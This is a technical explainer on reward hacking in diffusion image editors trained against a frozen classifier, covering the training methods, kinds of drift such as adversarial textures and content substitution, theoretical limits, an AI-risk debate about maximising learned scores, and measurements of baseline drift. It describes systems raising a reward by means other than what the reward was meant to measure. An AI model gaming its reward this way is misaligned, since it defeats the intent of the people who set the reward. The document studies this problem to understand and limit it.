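# Reward hacking in image editors trained against a frozen classifier

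## How an image editor is trained against a frozen classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a list, such as frog, owl or teapot. An image editor here means a generative model that takes a picture (the source image), sometimes with a written prompt, and returns a changed version of it. Some pictures are hard to recognise because they are blurred or because the animal in them is the same colour as the leaves it sits on. The people who need them recognised often cannot retrain the classifier, because another company may own it or other systems may depend on its present behaviour, but they can change the picture. An editor that made a frog stand out from the leaves before the photograph reached the classifier could improve recognition without changing the classifier. *Gaussian Glasses*, a student project at MIT by Astrom, Zhu and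 Gaitskell, tested this idea on photographs of camouflaged animals.

The classifier's score serves as the editor's reward. The editor changes a picture, the classifier scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the editor to raise later scores. The classifier is frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed throughout. It receives only the edited picture, not the source, so an edit that brings out a frog already in the photograph and an edit that paints a new frog over it can earn the same reward.

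### Logits, probabilities and CLIP

A classifier gives each class a raw score called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a photograph gets logits of 2 for frog, 1 for toad and 0 for leaf. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67 per cent for frog, 24 for toad and 9 for leaf. If an edit raises the frog logit to 3 without changing the others, the probability of frog rises to 84 per cent.

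Now suppose the edit raises all three logits by 1. The frog logit is again 3, but the probabilities don't change, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. A reward based on the frog logit would therefore be the same for both edits. The usual alternative is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which falls from 0.41 to 0.17 in the first case and stays at 0.41 in the second. Astrom and colleagues minimised cross-entropy in one set of runs. In another, they rewarded the rise in the true class's logit, because they found that rewards based on probabilities were too flat to learn from.

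Many experiments in this field use CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and one that does the same for text. Training on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet pushed each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP has no built-in list of classes, so to use it as a classifier, one writes a short description for each class, such as "a photo of a frog", and measures the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each description's, which is how nearly the two point in the same direction. These similarities, multiplied by a constant, serve as logits. The text embeddings need computing only once, and *Generative Models* (2026) explains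 that they then act as the fixed weights of an ordinary classifier.

The multiplying constant can turn small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Radford and colleagues let training choose it, with a ceiling of 100. At that ceiling, an image with similarity 0.27 to the frog description and 0.25 to the toad description gets logits of 27 and 25, and the softmax over these two classes gives frog 88 per cent. Equal similarities would give 50 per cent. An editor trained to raise CLIP's frog probability therefore has to change the direction of the image's embedding only slightly, and it can use anything in the picture that shifts the embedding the right way. Since CLIP learned from captions, that presumably includes the surroundings in which frogs tend to appear.

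### The editing loop

Most of these editors are diffusion models. A diffusion model is trained on pictures with added random noise. It learns to predict the noise, so that subtracting the prediction leaves a cleaner picture. After training, it can start from pure noise and produce a realistic image over many small steps. Working on every pixel takes a lot of computation, so *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved the process into a smaller space. An encoder compresses the picture into a grid of numbers called a latent, the diffusion model works on the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. With compression by a factor of 8 in each direction, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. A text prompt can steer the denoising through cross-attention, which lets each part of the latent draw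 on the words of the prompt. Stable Diffusion, the model used in much of the work on reward training, has this design.

To make an editor out of a generator, one starts from the source image in place of pure noise. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, set out the procedure, which in a latent diffusion model runs as follows:

1. The encoder turns the source image into a latent, z.
2. The program mixes in random noise ε up to a chosen level t, giving zₜ = αₜz + σₜε. The weight σₜ on the noise grows with t, and in the common version of the scheme the weight αₜ on the source shrinks.
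3. The denoiser removes the noise step by step, from level t down to zero, following the prompt if there is one.
4. The decoder turns the cleaned latent into the edited picture.

The noise strength t determines how much of the source survives. At zero there is no noise to remove, and at full strength the source is gone and the result is a random realistic picture. In between, the noise wipes out fine detail first and leaves the broad layout, and the denoiser then adds detail of a kind that was common in its training data. Meng and colleagues turned coarse stroke paintings into photographs and found that strengths between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well, with higher strengths making the pictures more realistic but less faithful to the painting. They also proved an upper bound, which grows with the amount of noise, on the distance between input and output. But the proof assumes a limit on the size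 of the denoiser's output, and training on a reward changes the denoiser, so a modest noise strength is a weaker safeguard after such training.

Some loss occurs even without noise. *SDXL* (2023), which introduced a later version of Stable Diffusion, measured how well the autoencoders of successive versions reproduce photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. The first version's autoencoder reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.4 decibels, or a typical error of about 17 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. The newer one reached 24.7 decibels, or about 15 levels. The loss affects details such as small text and the texture of fur. An editor built on these autoencoders therefore cannot return the source image unchanged, whatever the reward.

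### Three ways of applying the score

Every stage of the loop is differentiable, and so is the classifier. A program can therefore use backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, to work backwards from the score through the classifier, the decoder and the denoising steps, and calculate how a tiny change in each of the denoiser's weights would affect the score. It then shifts all of these weights slightly in the direction that raises the score, leaving the classifier unchanged. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to Stable Diffusion as a text-to-image generator, and Astrom and colleagues applied it to an editor.

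The obstacle is memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every denoising step. Clark and colleagues recomputed most of these when needed instead of storing them, and they trained only a small set of added weights, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where a layer multiplies its input by a large matrix W, LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, which have far fewer entries to learn. They also tried working backwards through only the last few steps. This saved computation and trained better, since the gradients grew explosively as they passed through more steps. Using a single step gave the best return for the computation. The weights trained this way also changed the picture when the program used them early in the denoising.

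Reinforcement learning does without the backward pass through the classifier. The version most used for diffusion models is DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), from Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. It treats denoising as a chain of decisions in which each step picks the next, slightly cleaner picture from a bell-shaped distribution around the denoiser's prediction. The probability of a whole finished image is intractable, but the probability of each single pick has a simple formula, and so the training procedure can make a pick more or less likely. The direction in which it moves the weights is the average, over many sampled images, of

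r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

where x₀ is the finished image, c the prompt, r the reward, and ∇ log p the change in weights that would make that step more probable. In practice Black and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that they averaged zero for each prompt. Suppose four edits of one photograph raise the frog logit by 0, 1, 1 and 2. The average is 1, so the update makes every step that led to the last edit a little more probable and every step that led to the first a little less. It leaves the middle two as they were.

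The reward can be any number from any source, including a classifier on someone else's server that returns only scores. *VGGRPO* (2026), a work on video generation, still uses this formulation for the same reason. The formulation is less efficient than backpropagation, because scoring an image yields only one number, while backpropagation yields a direction for every weight. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, their backpropagation method raised the score of an aesthetic-quality predictor more than 200 times faster than DDPO. But backpropagation requires a differentiable reward. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), a tutorial, points out that when the real reward is a black box, one must first train a differentiable imitation of it. The imitation adds its own errors to those of the original reward.

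The classifier can also guide edits one image at a time, without any change to the editor's weights. The crudest method drops the generative model and changes the pixels directly in whatever direction raises the classifier's score. Guidance methods keep the denoiser and use the classifier to adjust each denoising step. As Black and colleagues describe it, the original form of guidance needs a classifier trained on noisy images, which rules out most frozen ones. Later methods give the classifier the denoiser's current estimate of the finished image. That estimate is blurry while much noise remains, and Chang, Kim and Ye (2025), in *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control*, argue that adjustments based on it can damage the structure of the source image. Their own method adjusts the whole path from a noisy latent to the source image. It looks for the adjustments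 u that minimise ½∫‖u‖²dt − r(x₁), where x₁ is the edited image and r is the reward. The first term penalises departures from the original path, so each departure must raise the reward enough to offset its penalty.

Guidance is slow. On one graphics processor, Black and colleagues needed almost two minutes per image for one guidance method, compared with four seconds for a model they had already trained. Guidance also requires someone to choose which class's logit to raise, such as "frog", which is a limitation for recognition. A trained editor can learn from labelled pictures and then edit new ones without labels. Guidance has no earlier stage in which to use labels, so it must either be given the class when it edits or follow the classifier's first guess, which would tend to make a wrong guess more confident.

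### Reward hacking and drift

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Usage varies somewhat. Clark and colleagues apply the term to a generator that loses its variety and settles on one high-scoring kind of image, while Black and colleagues use "overoptimization" for a model that earns a high reward but has moved too far from its original training to be useful. An editor's output can be judged against a more definite standard, the source image. Drift is any unrequested difference between the source and the edit. It can occur without hacking, as when the autoencoder loses detail, and an editor can hack the reward with almost no drift that a person would notice.

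An adversarial change alters the classifier's score but not what a person sees. For example, the editor can add grain too faint for anyone to notice to a photograph of a coffee mug and sharply raise the score for "teapot".

An off-target change alters something the edit was supposed to leave alone. For example, suppose someone photographs a small boat on a trailer in a driveway and wants the boat to be easier to recognise. Boats in training pictures are mostly on water, so the editor adds water to the driveway, but it may not make the boat itself any clearer.

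In content substitution, the editor goes further and replaces what the source shows with a typical picture of the rewarded class. For example, it might turn a dim snapshot of a family's grey cat under the sofa into a sharp portrait of a tabby facing the camera. The classifier correctly labels the output as a cat, even though the picture no longer shows the family's cat.

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that prompts for a bear, a dog or a mouse would produce pictures that a frozen ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labels "cat". The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures. They describe these pictures as adversarial examples, but the textures are visible, unlike the imperceptible noise often associated with that term. The difference matters when training an editor because a penalty on visible differences between the source and the edit acts on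 such textures but may miss imperceptible noise entirely.

### Restoration and requested change

Two tasks use the same training setup, often with the same reward formula. In restoration, the source already shows the target class, but poorly, and the edit has to preserve it. For example, a camouflaged frog must remain the same frog, in the same posture, on the same leaves. In requested change, the user wants a new class and everything else preserved. Chang and colleagues include such a task, called counterfactual generation, to learn what a classifier's decision depends on. They reward the logit of a class that the source does not show, chosen to be close to the original class, and ask for as little other change as possible.

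In both restoration and requested change, the reward is the logit of a named class, so a rise in the logit doesn't show which task the editor performed. Turning a toad into a convincing frog on the same leaf can be a successful requested change, but in restoration it is an error, even if the frog is sharp. Measures of drift also have to be interpreted according to the task. A large perceptual distance between source and edit is a warning sign in restoration, whereas some distance is expected in a requested change. For a requested change, a distance close to zero together with a large jump in the score would be suspicious, since it suggests an adversarial change.

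The tasks also differ in whether the prompt may include the class label. A request to change the class has to name the new one, so including it is legitimate. In restoration, the classifier is supposed to determine the label. If the prompt gives it to the editor, the editor can draw a typical member of the class even when the source contains no usable evidence of one, and the classifier's correct answer then comes from the prompt.

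## Theory: what a classifier score can and cannot demand of an edit

### The objective and its missing source term

Let x be the source image, y its true class, x′ the edited image, and L(x, y) the logit that the frozen classifier gives picture x for class y. Rewarding the rise in the true class's logit, as Astrom and colleagues did, amounts to choosing the editor's weights θ to maximise

J(θ) = E[L(x′, y) − L(x, y)] = E[L(x′, y)] − E[L(x, y)]

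where E is the average over photographs and over the random noise used in editing. The subtraction makes J look like a comparison between the edit and its source, but changing the weights changes only x′. The average source logit depends on the photographs and the classifier, and it has the same value whatever the editor does. Suppose it is 20. An editor whose outputs average 28 then earns 8, an editor whose outputs average 25 earns 5, and their ranking would be the same without any subtraction.

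In reinforcement learning, the subtraction can still make training steadier. Suppose an easy photograph has a source logit of 28, a hard one has 12, and the editor makes two versions of each, one that leaves the logit unchanged and one that raises it by 2. Without the subtraction, the rewards are 28 and 30 for the easy photograph and 12 and 14 for the hard one, so a single update strongly reinforces the steps that produced the easy photograph's useless edit. This effect averages out over many samples, because the probabilities of all possible edits of one photograph add up to 1 and cannot all rise, but it makes individual updates noisy. With the subtraction, the rewards are 0 and 2 for both photographs, and the updates keep the same average direction with less variance. If the edited logits no longer follow the source logits, the subtraction adds variance instead. Under backpropagation, the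 subtraction has no effect, because the source logit does not depend on the editor's weights.

Suppose the editor receives the label. Among all the pictures it can produce, some picture has the highest frog logit. An editor that returns this picture for every frog photograph, and does the same for every other class, is optimal under this objective even though it ignores its source. It scores at least as high on each photograph as any other editor, including a faithful one.

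A label-blind editor has to look at the source, but only for evidence about the class. Let p(y | x) be the probability that a photograph like x shows class y. The best output for x is then the picture x′ that maximises

Σ_y p(y | x) · L(x′, y)

and the source enters this sum only through p(y | x). If a photograph of an animal on a leaf and a photograph of an animal on a stone are both 60 per cent likely to show a frog and 40 per cent likely to show a toad, the same output is best for both. That output need not even be a good frog. A stock frog picture with logits of 30 for frog and 20 for toad earns 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 on average, while a blend of the two animals with a logit of 28 for each earns 28.

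### A higher logit with the same wrong answer

The logit reward can also be positive for an edit that makes recognition worse. Suppose a frog photograph gets a logit of 25 for frog and 26 for toad, so the classifier wrongly labels it a toad. An edit raises the frog logit to 28 and the toad logit to 30. The reward is 3, but the gap between the logits has widened from 1 to 2. If these are the only two classes, the probability of frog has fallen from 27 to 12 per cent. Such edits are probably not rare, since frogs and toads share most of their visible features and sharpening a blurred animal could easily raise both logits.

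Cross-entropy avoids this. With two classes, the loss on a frog photograph is log(1 + e^g), where g is the toad logit minus the frog logit, so the loss depends only on the gap between them. Here the loss rises from 1.31 to 2.13, and training would discourage the edit. A loss below 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) also guarantees that the classifier predicts the true class, however many classes there are, because that class then has more than half of the probability.

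Cross-entropy also removes the advantage of the blended animal with inflated logits. For a photograph that is 60 per cent likely to show a frog, the average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the classifier gives the edited picture a 60 per cent probability of frog and 40 per cent of toad. The stock frog, which the classifier labels with near certainty, has an average loss of 4.0 because its loss is very high in the 40 per cent of cases where the animal is a toad. Training on cross-entropy therefore somewhat discourages a label-blind editor from overstating what the photograph shows.

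The loss depends only on the edited picture and the label, not on the source image, so any picture that produces the right probabilities will do. Suppose the photograph does show a frog and the editor has good evidence of it. A careful edit that brings out the actual animal and gets logits of 28 for frog and 26 for toad has a loss of 0.13. A stock frog with logits of 30 and 20 has a loss of 0.00005. The classifier labels both correctly, but further training would favour the stock frog.

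### Processing cannot add evidence about the class

Information theory does set one limit on what an editor can achieve, provided that the editor does not receive the label. Mutual information, I(x; y), measures how much a picture reduces one's uncertainty about its class. The data processing inequality is

I(x; y) ≥ I(x′; y)

and it holds whenever the label can affect the edited picture only by way of the source. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, give the matching result for error rates with two classes. The best possible classifier for the processed pictures makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier for the originals. "Best possible" here means a classifier that always picks the most probable class given the picture, using the true probabilities. It is usually called the Bayes classifier, and no real system is likely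 to match it on photographs.

An editor trained on labelled pictures can still satisfy the condition on a new photograph, because its weights were fixed before that photograph arrived. Turgeman and Tirer make the same point about a denoiser trained in advance. The condition fails when the new photograph's label reaches the editor another way, such as through the prompt.

Processing can also leave the best classifier's error rate unchanged. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) gives the exact condition. With two classes, no output can arise both from a source that favours one class and from a source that favours the other. This is a weak requirement. An editor meets it by returning one fixed frog picture whenever a frog is more likely and one fixed toad picture otherwise. Its output carries a single bit about the photograph, and the posture, leaf,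 light and individual animal are lost, yet the best classifier does no worse on the outputs than on the originals. The inequality therefore rules out an editor that creates evidence about the class but allows one that discards everything else.

### The ceiling for a label-blind editor

An editor may greatly improve the results of a frozen classifier, unlike those of the best possible classifier. Liyanaarachchi, Akkoc and colleagues (2026) found the limit of this improvement in *The Hidden Perception Constraint in Task-Aware Compression*. They study a sender who compresses pictures for a distant server, where a classifier made for different data labels them. Their lemma covers any rule, random or not, that turns a source into a new picture without access to the label, so it applies to label-blind editors.

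The classifier divides the set of all possible pictures into decision regions, one for each answer. Let p_e(x′) be the classifier's error rate on the edited pictures and p_e* the error rate of the best possible classifier on the sources. The lemma is

p_e(x′) ≥ p_e*

The proof takes one source photograph at a time. Suppose a photograph is 70 per cent likely to show a frog and 30 per cent likely to show a toad, and the editor sends it into the frog region with probability w and into the toad region otherwise. The classifier is then right with probability 0.7w + 0.3(1 − w). This is a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.3, so it is at most 0.7, and it equals 0.7 only when w is 1. Averaging over all photographs gives the lemma.

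The editor reaches the bound when it sends every source into the region of that source's most probable class. Any picture in that region works, whether it is a careful restoration, a stock photograph or a pattern that no person would recognize as that class, because the proof uses only the label the classifier assigns to the picture.

The same work measures how little information about the source is needed to reach the minimum error. The sender has to transmit enough bits to identify the most probable class, plus any more that the distortion limit requires. With ten equally common digits, identifying the class takes 3.32 bits, whereas a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels occupies 24,576 bits before compression. If the distortion limit is loose enough, the 3.32 bits suffice.

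Liyanaarachchi and colleagues also ran an experiment of this kind, compressing photographs of house numbers for a receiving classifier trained only on handwritten digits. That classifier misread 0.77 per cent of handwritten digits but 89.3 per cent of the raw house numbers, barely better than picking a digit at random. The sender had a second classifier, trained on house numbers, with an error rate of 7.9 per cent. The researchers trained the compression to keep each reconstruction near its source while making the reconstructions of each digit resemble handwritten versions of that digit. They did not use the receiving classifier or its gradients in this training. Classification errors fell considerably when the distortion limit was not too tight.

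One of their theorems bounds the error rate under complete replacement. If the outputs for each predicted digit were distributed exactly like handwritten examples of that digit, the error rate would be at most 7.9 per cent plus 1.09 times 0.77 per cent, or about 8.7 per cent. A system that discarded the house number and drew its guess as a handwritten digit would therefore cut the error rate from 89.3 per cent to below 9 per cent. That may be exactly what is needed for the receiving server, but it would be useless to someone who wanted a clearer photograph of the house number.

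A simpler case separates the label's contribution from the source's. Suppose a set of murky photographs shows frogs and toads in equal numbers. The best possible guess from a photograph is right 70 per cent of the time, and the frozen classifier is right 55 per cent of the time. An editor that does not receive the label makes the best possible guess and outputs a stock picture of that animal, which the classifier always recognises but which does not resemble the source. This raises the classifier's accuracy to 70 per cent. An editor that receives the label can output the correct stock picture every time, which raises accuracy to 100 per cent.

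Even the most skilful restoration that kept each animal and its surroundings intact could not raise accuracy above 70 per cent, the limit set by the best possible classifier. A rise from 55 to 70 is therefore compatible with both restoration and replacement. A result well above 70 would show that the label had reached the editor, but in practice nobody knows the limit, because nobody has the best possible classifier. On a test of 100 photographs, an editor whose true accuracy is 70 per cent will also often score 74 or 75 by chance.

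### What limits on distortion and realism add

An obvious remedy is to limit how far the edited picture may depart from what it should look like. Liu and colleagues analysed this for restoration. In their setting there is an ideal original, o, which some process such as blur or noise has degraded into the source x, and a restoration method turns x into x′. For a predefined classifier, they define the classification-distortion-perception function as

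C(D, P) = min error(x′), subject to E[Δ(o, x′)] ≤ D and d(p_o, p_x′) ≤ P

The minimum is taken over all restoration methods. Δ measures the difference between two individual pictures, and D limits its average. The other measure, d, compares whole distributions, and P limits it. It is small when the restored pictures, taken together, have the same statistics as the originals, which Liu and colleagues use as a stand-in for looking natural. C(D, P) is thus the lowest error rate the fixed classifier can have within both limits.

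They prove that C never increases when either limit is relaxed, because a method that satisfies a strict limit also satisfies a looser one. They also prove that C is convex, provided that d is convex in the distribution of restored pictures, as most common measures are. Suppose the lowest error is 30 per cent at a distortion limit of 0.2 and 10 per cent at a limit of 0.6. Tossing a coin for each picture to choose between the two methods would give an average distortion of at most 0.4 and an error of 20 per cent, so the lowest error at a limit of 0.4 is at most 20 per cent. Equal increases in the limit therefore reduce the error by less and less, and later ones may help very little while still allowing pictures to drift further.

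Liu and colleagues conclude that distortion, unnaturalness and classification error cannot all be minimal at once. Their theorem allows exceptions, however, because they prove only that the tradeoff function is convex and never increases, which is also true of a constant function. There may be sets of pictures with no tradeoff, where the most faithful restoration is also the easiest to classify.

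The distortion limit is an upper bound, so the minimisation ranks the methods that satisfy it only by their error rate. If the stock-picture editor satisfies the limit, it ranks equal to a faithful restorer with the same error rate and above one with a slightly higher rate. Tightening the limit helps, but a low average distortion still allows large changes to some photographs. In the frog and toad example, an editor could leave a photograph alone whenever the classifier's answer already matches the editor's guess, and replace it with a stock picture otherwise. Suppose the classifier and the editor disagree on a quarter of the photographs, and a stock picture lies at a distance of 0.8 from a typical source. The average distance between source and edit is then 0.2 and accuracy is the full 70 per cent, but a quarter of the photographs show a different animal.

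The limit on perceptual difference does not prevent this, because it applies to the collection and not to matched pairs. An editor could replace each photograph with a randomly chosen real photograph of the class it had guessed. As long as it guessed frog and toad equally often, its outputs would have the same distribution as real photographs and d would be zero, but no output would need to show the animal in its source. Something similar happened in the house-number experiment, where Liyanaarachchi and colleagues matched the outputs to handwritten digits as a whole rather than class by class. When they allowed a lot of distortion, the system generated digits independently of the source image, and a closer match to handwriting then made classification worse.

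Liu and colleagues measure the distance from the ideal original, which an experimenter has when the blur was added on purpose. A photograph of a camouflaged frog has no such original, and someone who trains an editor on real photographs usually has to measure the distance from the source image instead. A limit of zero then forbids any edit and leaves the classifier at 55 per cent. The proofs of both properties also hold for this distance, but a strict limit now blocks improvements as well as drift.

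Based on their theorem, Liu and colleagues recommend that when nobody knows how the pictures were degraded, researchers keep a fixed classifier and search for a restoration method with the classification error as the objective, or as one of several. If classification error is the only objective, the search leads to the stock-picture editor. Their own function, with its two limits, is a safer model to follow than this advice.

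### Why editing can still help an imperfect classifier

A gain from editing can be legitimate despite the data processing inequality, because the inequality compares best possible classifiers and a frozen classifier isn't one. In the example, the frozen classifier reaches 55 per cent where the photographs support 70. An edit can legitimately close that gap by putting evidence already in the picture into a form the classifier can use. Turgeman and Tirer regard this as trivially expected when the pictures differ from those the classifier was trained on and the processing reduces the difference.

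They set out to prove that processing can help even when the classifier is trained afresh on the processed data and the test pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. Their model has two equally likely classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions. The classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from N labelled examples and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. As N grows, it approaches the best possible classifier. The processing step projects the points onto k dimensions, fewer than d, while preserving the distance between the two true centres.

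When d is large, the error rate is approximately

Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) )

where Q(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a, and S measures how well separated the classes are. Projection replaces d with k and leaves S alone, so the fraction inside Q grows and the error falls. For example, with S = 2.25, 500 examples per class and a reduction from 2,000 dimensions to 1,000, the formula gives a drop from 13.8 per cent errors to 10.6. The best possible classifier would make 6.7 per cent. The gain exists for every finite N and vanishes only as N goes to infinity. What the classifier lacked was accurate estimates of the centres, and with fewer irrelevant dimensions there is less noise in those estimates.

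Turgeman and Tirer also found this pattern with real networks. They added noise to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained classifiers either on the noisy pictures or on versions cleaned by a denoiser that had learned from 15,000 other pictures without labels. Denoising reduced the errors, and the relative reduction first grew and then shrank as the number of labelled examples increased, as the theory predicts.

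A higher score after editing is therefore not in itself evidence of reward hacking. The projection in the proof keeps the direction that separates the classes and reduces the variation within each class, which is what makes one frog different from another. Losing that variation is harmless to someone who only wants labels, but for someone who wants the same frog back it is drift, even though it genuinely improves recognition. The proof shows that some processing is useful, but not that faithful processing is enough to get the benefit.

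### Sampling a concept and maximising it

These results leave open what the highest-scoring picture of a frog would look like. It might be a typical frog, or it might be something bizarre that only the classifier would label a frog. The same question came up about faces in a dispute over whether advanced AI systems would share human values.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile, so that a machine whose goals left out a single component, such as the dislike of boredom, might bring about a future that people would find worthless. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, yet image generators trained on photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, much as a person listing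 human values from memory might leave out the dislike of boredom. A system that learns from many examples picks up features that nobody thought to list, and its remaining errors tend to be small. Grace suggests that if AI systems learn values as well as they have learned faces, they may carry them out better than people do.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that some small errors are harmless. If a learned score is within ε of the true value for every possible picture, the picture with the highest learned score is at most 2ε worse than the truly best one, because the learned score can underrate the best picture by ε and overrate the chosen one by ε. But training makes the learned score accurate only on the kinds of pictures that occur in training, and the score may be wildly wrong on others. A search for the highest score will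 tend to find pictures that the score overrates.

They also deny that generated faces test this. A face generator shows that a system can produce new examples of something it has seen many times. To perform better than anything in the data, a system must search for outputs that score higher than the examples do. With faces, the obvious way to search is to optimise an image against a network that classifies whether something is a face. Jenner and Treutlein observe that the image such a network rates most highly is not a face.

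The two sides describe different operations. Sampling means drawing a picture x′ with probability p(x′ | frog), its probability among pictures of frogs. Maximising means choosing the x′ with the largest L(x′, frog), however improbable that picture is. Suppose that one in a million of a generator's pictures is a meaningless pattern to which the classifier gives a frog logit of 50, and that genuine frogs never score above 30. Someone who draws one picture will almost certainly get a frog. If they draw 100 and keep the highest-scoring one, they have a 0.01 per cent chance of ending up with the pattern. With a million draws the chance is 63 per cent, and an exhaustive search always finds the pattern. The classifier is equally good in all of these cases, so the different results come only from the amount of selection.

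Grace's argument is sound for a system that samples, and her side has a fair answer to the objection about maximising, which is that nobody has to maximise the judge alone. A generator can supply realistic pictures and the judge's scores can be used to choose among them, which produces good images in practice. Jenner and Treutlein's side can reply that the generator prevents bizarre results by keeping the output close to what is typical, which doesn't help when the goal lies outside the typical. This objection is serious for ambitious uses of AI, but it has less force for photographs of frogs, because clear ones are plentiful and nobody needs one better than those that already exist.

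Before reward training, a diffusion editor samples from pictures that look realistic. Each training update then shifts its output towards pictures with higher classifier scores. The total shift depends on how long training lasts and on any penalty for departing from the original model. The result may fall between realistic sampling and pure score maximisation, like the bears and mice with cat-like textures that Clark and colleagues obtained from a classifier's "cat" score.

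Even if an editor's generator keeps every output realistic, the search for a high score is likely to end at a clear, typical frog, which is content substitution. If the generator allows unrealistic outputs, the search may end at an adversarial pattern. Restoration requires a sample from a third distribution, p(x′ | x), the clear pictures that this scene could have produced in better light or from a better angle. The classifier's score provides no information about that distribution beyond the class, so the rest has to come from the editor's original training or from a separate term that compares the edit with its source.

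## Observation: how far editors drift when no score is being maximised

Suppose an editor trained on a classifier's score turns a green frog on a leaf slightly yellow. The reward may be responsible, but the same editor might have done this before the training. Several research groups have measured how much editors change pictures when they aren't being trained to raise a score, often by instructing them to change nothing. These measurements show the size of the baseline drift, but measuring how much a reward adds requires comparing the same editor before and after reward training, on the same photographs and at the same settings. Even then, the total drift could stay the same while its location changes, since training might make the editor preserve the leaf better and the frog worse.

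### Where the changes come from

The autoencoder and the added noise remove detail. A camouflaged frog's outline is among the first details lost because it differs only faintly from the leaf. The denoiser then fills the gaps with what was common in its training data.

This pull toward the training average grows with the noise. Suppose one spot on a frog's back has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while such spots average 0.5 in the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 0.1, and both follow bell curves, the best estimate weights the noisy reading and the training average equally, so the restored brightness averages 0.65. If the noise doubles to 0.2, the training average gets four times the weight of the reading, and the restored brightness averages 0.56. Unusual animals therefore drift most. A real denoiser also uses the surrounding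 pixels, which weakens the pull, but those pixels are noisy too.

### The Drift Kernel and NoOp-Bench

In *The Drift Kernel*, Ram and Elavazhagan (2026) measured what four editors do when prompted to make no change. Three were versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1 and SDXL), which add noise to the source and then remove it. The fourth was InstructPix2Pix, which was trained to follow written editing instructions. The test set, *NoOp-Bench*, has 10,000 pictures: 2,000 aerial photographs, 2,500 faces, 3,000 everyday scenes and 2,500 artworks. Each editor processed every picture with the prompts "Make no change", "Identity" and "Do nothing" at a noise strength of 0.3, which gave 120,000 edits. On 100 of the pictures, they also varied the strength from 0.1 to 0.4 and tried three longer prompts for a pixel-perfect copy.

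At strength 0.3, the average pixel value changed by about 12 brightness levels out of 255 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 13 with version 2.1, 15 with SDXL and 11 with InstructPix2Pix. The table shows two more measures for the 100 pictures. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images look, and is zero for identical images. CLIP similarity is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the source and the edit, and is 1 for identical images.

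| Editor | LPIPS at 0.1 | at 0.2 | at 0.3 | at 0.4 | CLIP similarity at 0.1 | at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| SDXL | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

A similarity of 0.71 means that the embedding has turned by about 45 degrees. Such a shift can easily change a classifier's prediction. Astrom and colleagues found that editing images with Stable Diffusion, without reward training, cut CLIP's accuracy on camouflaged animals from 45 to 11 per cent. Changing the strength setting had little effect on InstructPix2Pix, probably because in its usual form it starts from pure noise and receives the source image as an extra input at every step.

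Drift also depended on the subject. The mean squared error, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0022 for aerial photographs, 0.0029 for faces, 0.0090 for everyday scenes and 0.0124 for artworks. These figures are a poor guide to what a person would notice. Some aerial photographs turned into shapeless patches while their error stayed low, and some faces changed expression. The editors also added new brush strokes to artworks and new leaves to foliage.

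Ram and Elavazhagan define the drift kernel of a model M as the expected squared difference between the source I₀ and the output I′ at noise strength σ, and they fit it with a simple curve:

K_M(σ) = E[‖I′ − I₀‖² | σ] ≈ k_M σ² + c_M

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the difference averaged over pixels, k is 0.0345 and c is 0.0028. At strength 0.3 the curve gives 0.0031 + 0.0028 = 0.0059, which matches the error in the large test. The constant c is the error that would remain without any noise, presumably because the autoencoder is lossy. It makes up almost half of the total here and about a quarter for SDXL. Both shares depend on extrapolating the curve to zero strength, since the lowest strength tested was 0.1.

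The theoretical argument for the curve starts from a latent μ in which random noise ε remains. For small noise, the decoder's output is approximately D(μ) + Jε, where the matrix J describes how each pixel responds to each number in the latent. The expected squared size of Jε is σ² times the trace of JJᵀ, so k depends only on the decoder. Ram and Elavazhagan conclude that rewording the prompt cannot remove drift.

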